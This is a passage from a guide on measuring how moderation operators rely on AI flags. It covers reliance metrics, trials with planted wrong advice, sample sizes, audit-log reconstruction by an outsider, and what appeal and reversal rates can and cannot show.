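Relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 14 out of 28, or 50%. Accuracy rises by eight points and exceeds the AI's own 80%. That would meet Schemmer and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people with advice to do better than either the people or the AI alone. Yet the operators now miss 14 of the 28 AI errors they would have caught by themselves. If those 14 items are threats to someone's life and the 30 corrected with the AI's help are rude messages, the company is worse off despite the higher accuracy.

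With these rates, advice improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 65% of items. In the looser queue, where one flag in twelve is right, advice would lower accuracy from about 70% to 40%. The real drop might be smaller, because operators there would probably learn to distrust the flags.

For yes-or-no questions, adding the two measures gives a quick check on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switched at random in 30% of disagreements would score 30% and 70%, for a total of 100%. The operators in the example total 125%, so they can tell the difference to some extent.

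Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers took the 28% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates look more like a habit of sticking with the first answer. When the screen highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, the rates were 39% and 31%, which suggests slightly better judgement.

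*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell cases apart. Operators who follow the AI too often may need to know its error rate, while those who can't tell the cases apart need better evidence. An overall gain doesn't show which problem a display has solved. For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

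### Designing the trial

The participants should be the company's own operators. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them the participants were lay people. The items can come from closed cases, with the conversation included. Each operator should see several displays in random order, such as the conversation alone, the current screen and the new screen. Each display should show the operator different items, and the items should rotate among the displays, as in the Snapchat experiment.

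Some of the AI's advice in the trial has to be wrong. Real errors from past audits are best, but there may be too few, so the company can plant more. Most of the errors should be near misses, such as labelling a threat as "harassment", because these lowered accuracy most in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment. A few items should pair a correct verdict with a false reason, to show whether operators notice. The trial also needs plenty of harmless messages, and it must not exclude operators who wrongly act on them. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, but in moderation that mistake is one of the main things to measure.

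Both reliance measures require operators to answer before they see the advice, and answering first may change how they treat it. If the live screen shows the advice immediately, some test items should too. For those items, the company can compare operators' accuracy with and without advice, separately for items where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

The company should write down its main measures before the trial so that it isn't tempted to report only the measures that improved. Guo and colleagues did this by registering their toxicity experiment in advance.

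It should then repeat the trial with new items after about six weeks of normal use, because operators may check a new tool carefully at first and stop once they have seen it be right for a month. The repeat also needs a condition without advice, because practice alone can improve accuracy, as in the DeepMind experiments. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

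### How many judgements are enough

The 50% in the worked example rests on only 28 items, so the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Published results can be just as imprecise. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. A company couldn't tell from that range whether the loss was small enough to ignore.

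To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60%, a trial needs about 390 relevant judgements per display. If only 28 judgements in 200 are relevant, each display needs nearly 2,800 judgements in total, or about 110 from each of 25 operators. This is a minimum, because one operator's judgements tend to resemble each other.

Planting more errors reduces the number of judgements needed, to about 1,100 per display if the AI were wrong on half the items. But operators might notice how bad the advice was and stop following it, and the trial would then measure their reliance on a worse tool than the one they use.

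A small trial can also make a harmful change look safe. Sekwenz and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their two AI displays when the AI was right, but a further test couldn't show that the two were within five points of each other.

### When experts dispute the right answer

Three experienced people can set the reference answers by judging each item independently, without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. If they still disagree about some items after discussion, the company should report the results for those items separately, since an operator who sides with the minority hasn't clearly made a mistake.

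Wrong reference answers distort the figures on AI errors most. Suppose 10 of the 200 reference answers are wrong, and the AI is right on eight of those items. Those eight will make up a fifth of the 40 recorded AI errors, and an operator who correctly follows the AI on them will appear to be over-relying on it.

### Planting items fairly

Airports have long tested security staff by planting items for them to find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that does this by adding images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the test less effective. A moderation company that tested its operators with invented threats would have the same problem if those threats differed noticeably from real ones, for example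 by having better spelling.

In a trial on closed cases, wrong advice can't hurt a user. In the live queue, the company can plant invented messages but shouldn't attach deliberately wrong advice to real people's cases, because an operator might follow it. Reviewing planted messages also takes operators' time away from real flags, so the company should plant few of them, and none when the queue is long.

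The company should tell operators that it plants test items, but not which ones. Operators should learn afterwards which advice was false, as participants did in the study by Sekwenz and colleagues. Planted items can also distress operators by exposing them to more abuse. Park and colleagues softened hateful comments, but a company can't do this with its test items if it wants to know how operators handle the originals. It should use the mildest items that still test the rule, let operators skip some, and never plant child abuse images.

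Airports also use planted images to identify officers who miss too many threats. In a trial of a new screen, it would be better not to show managers individual scores, because operators who fear for their jobs will take more care than usual, and the results will be a poor guide to how they work on an ordinary shift.

### Giving an outsider ten closed cases

The company can test its audit log by giving an outsider the records of ten closed cases. For each case, the outsider writes down what the system flagged and why, what the operator saw, which version of the rule applied, and who decided what, when and why.

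Financial auditing has a similar standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215*, which applies to audits of American public companies. It requires records that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work can understand. The records must include information that contradicts the audit's conclusion, and a spoken explanation alone can't make up for missing information. The outsider should therefore know the moderation rules but have no contact with the operators. In the record for message 24, they should find the calm conversation in messages 19 to 23 and see that the operator never opened messages 25 to 30.

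Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, adds that readers should be able to tell what they can rely on a decision for. The block on the sender of message 24 was based on a 30% chance of a real threat, so nobody should later treat it as proof of one.

Software can't replace the outsider. Brandes damaged three invented records in 164 different ways, and a standard format check caught only the missing required fields. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements of reasons from 25 platforms in the EU's public database. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. (A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the count is approximate.)

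The ten cases should include some dismissed flags and some decisions that software made alone. An entry such as "account muted" is little use if it doesn't identify the account or the length of the mute. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the log and whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action.

A case counts as reconstructed only if the outsider's account matches an independent record, such as a screen recording made with the operator's knowledge. Without that record, a false but tidy log would pass. The company can also delete a field from two of the logs, following a test that Zhao proposes but hasn't run. The correct answer for those two cases is "can't tell", and an outsider who guesses fails the case.

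If the outsider can reconstruct only six of the ten cases, the log needs work. Reconstructing all ten is encouraging, but as many as a quarter of the company's cases could still be impossible to reconstruct.

### What appeals and reversals can show

A falling reversal rate does not by itself show that a new tool works, because the rate also depends on who appeals. Suppose a company blocks 1,000 players a month. Before the change, 50 appeal and 15 win, a reversal rate of 30%. The new tool also sends players a clearer notice with a link for appeals, so 100 now appeal and 20 win. The rate has fallen to 20% and the number of reversals has risen, but the operators may be deciding exactly as before.

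Rates from different bodies are even harder to compare. The European Commission gives an overturn rate of 30% for appeals made directly to platforms, but Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions for which it could review the content, or 88% if its default decisions are included. None of these is the platforms' error rate, because people choose which decisions to contest.

Reversals are more useful for finding rules that cause trouble. Where the centre reviewed the content, it overturned 65% of removals under rules on restricted goods and 45% of removals for hate speech. It also overturned 70% of decisions to leave up reported hate speech, so a company might first check what its operators are missing in hate speech cases.

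People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. If the operator had dismissed the flag on message 24, neither player would have known about it. A second operator should therefore independently review a random sample of all decisions, including dismissals.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are faster and agreement with the AI is higher | Operators accept advice without reading the evidence | Plant wrong advice in a trial and measure relative self-reliance |
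| Accuracy rises overall but falls where the AI is wrong | The explanation persuades operators | Test the same evidence without the verdict |
| Operators rarely switch, even when the advice is right | Too many false alarms, or a habit of keeping the first answer | Compare switching rates for right and wrong advice |
| Operators like the screen but are no more accurate | The explanations only seem helpful | Test whether they rate deliberately poor explanations as highly |
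| Results get worse after several weeks | Operators have stopped checking, or the cases have changed | Repeat the trial with new items and a condition without advice |
| Operators catch planted errors much more often than real ones | The planted items are easy to recognise | Ask operators to guess which items are planted |
| The reversal rate falls after a redesign | Different people are appealing | Review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed |
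| The outsider can name the action but not the reason | The log lacks the evidence or the operator's explanation | Compare the log entry with a recording of the screen |
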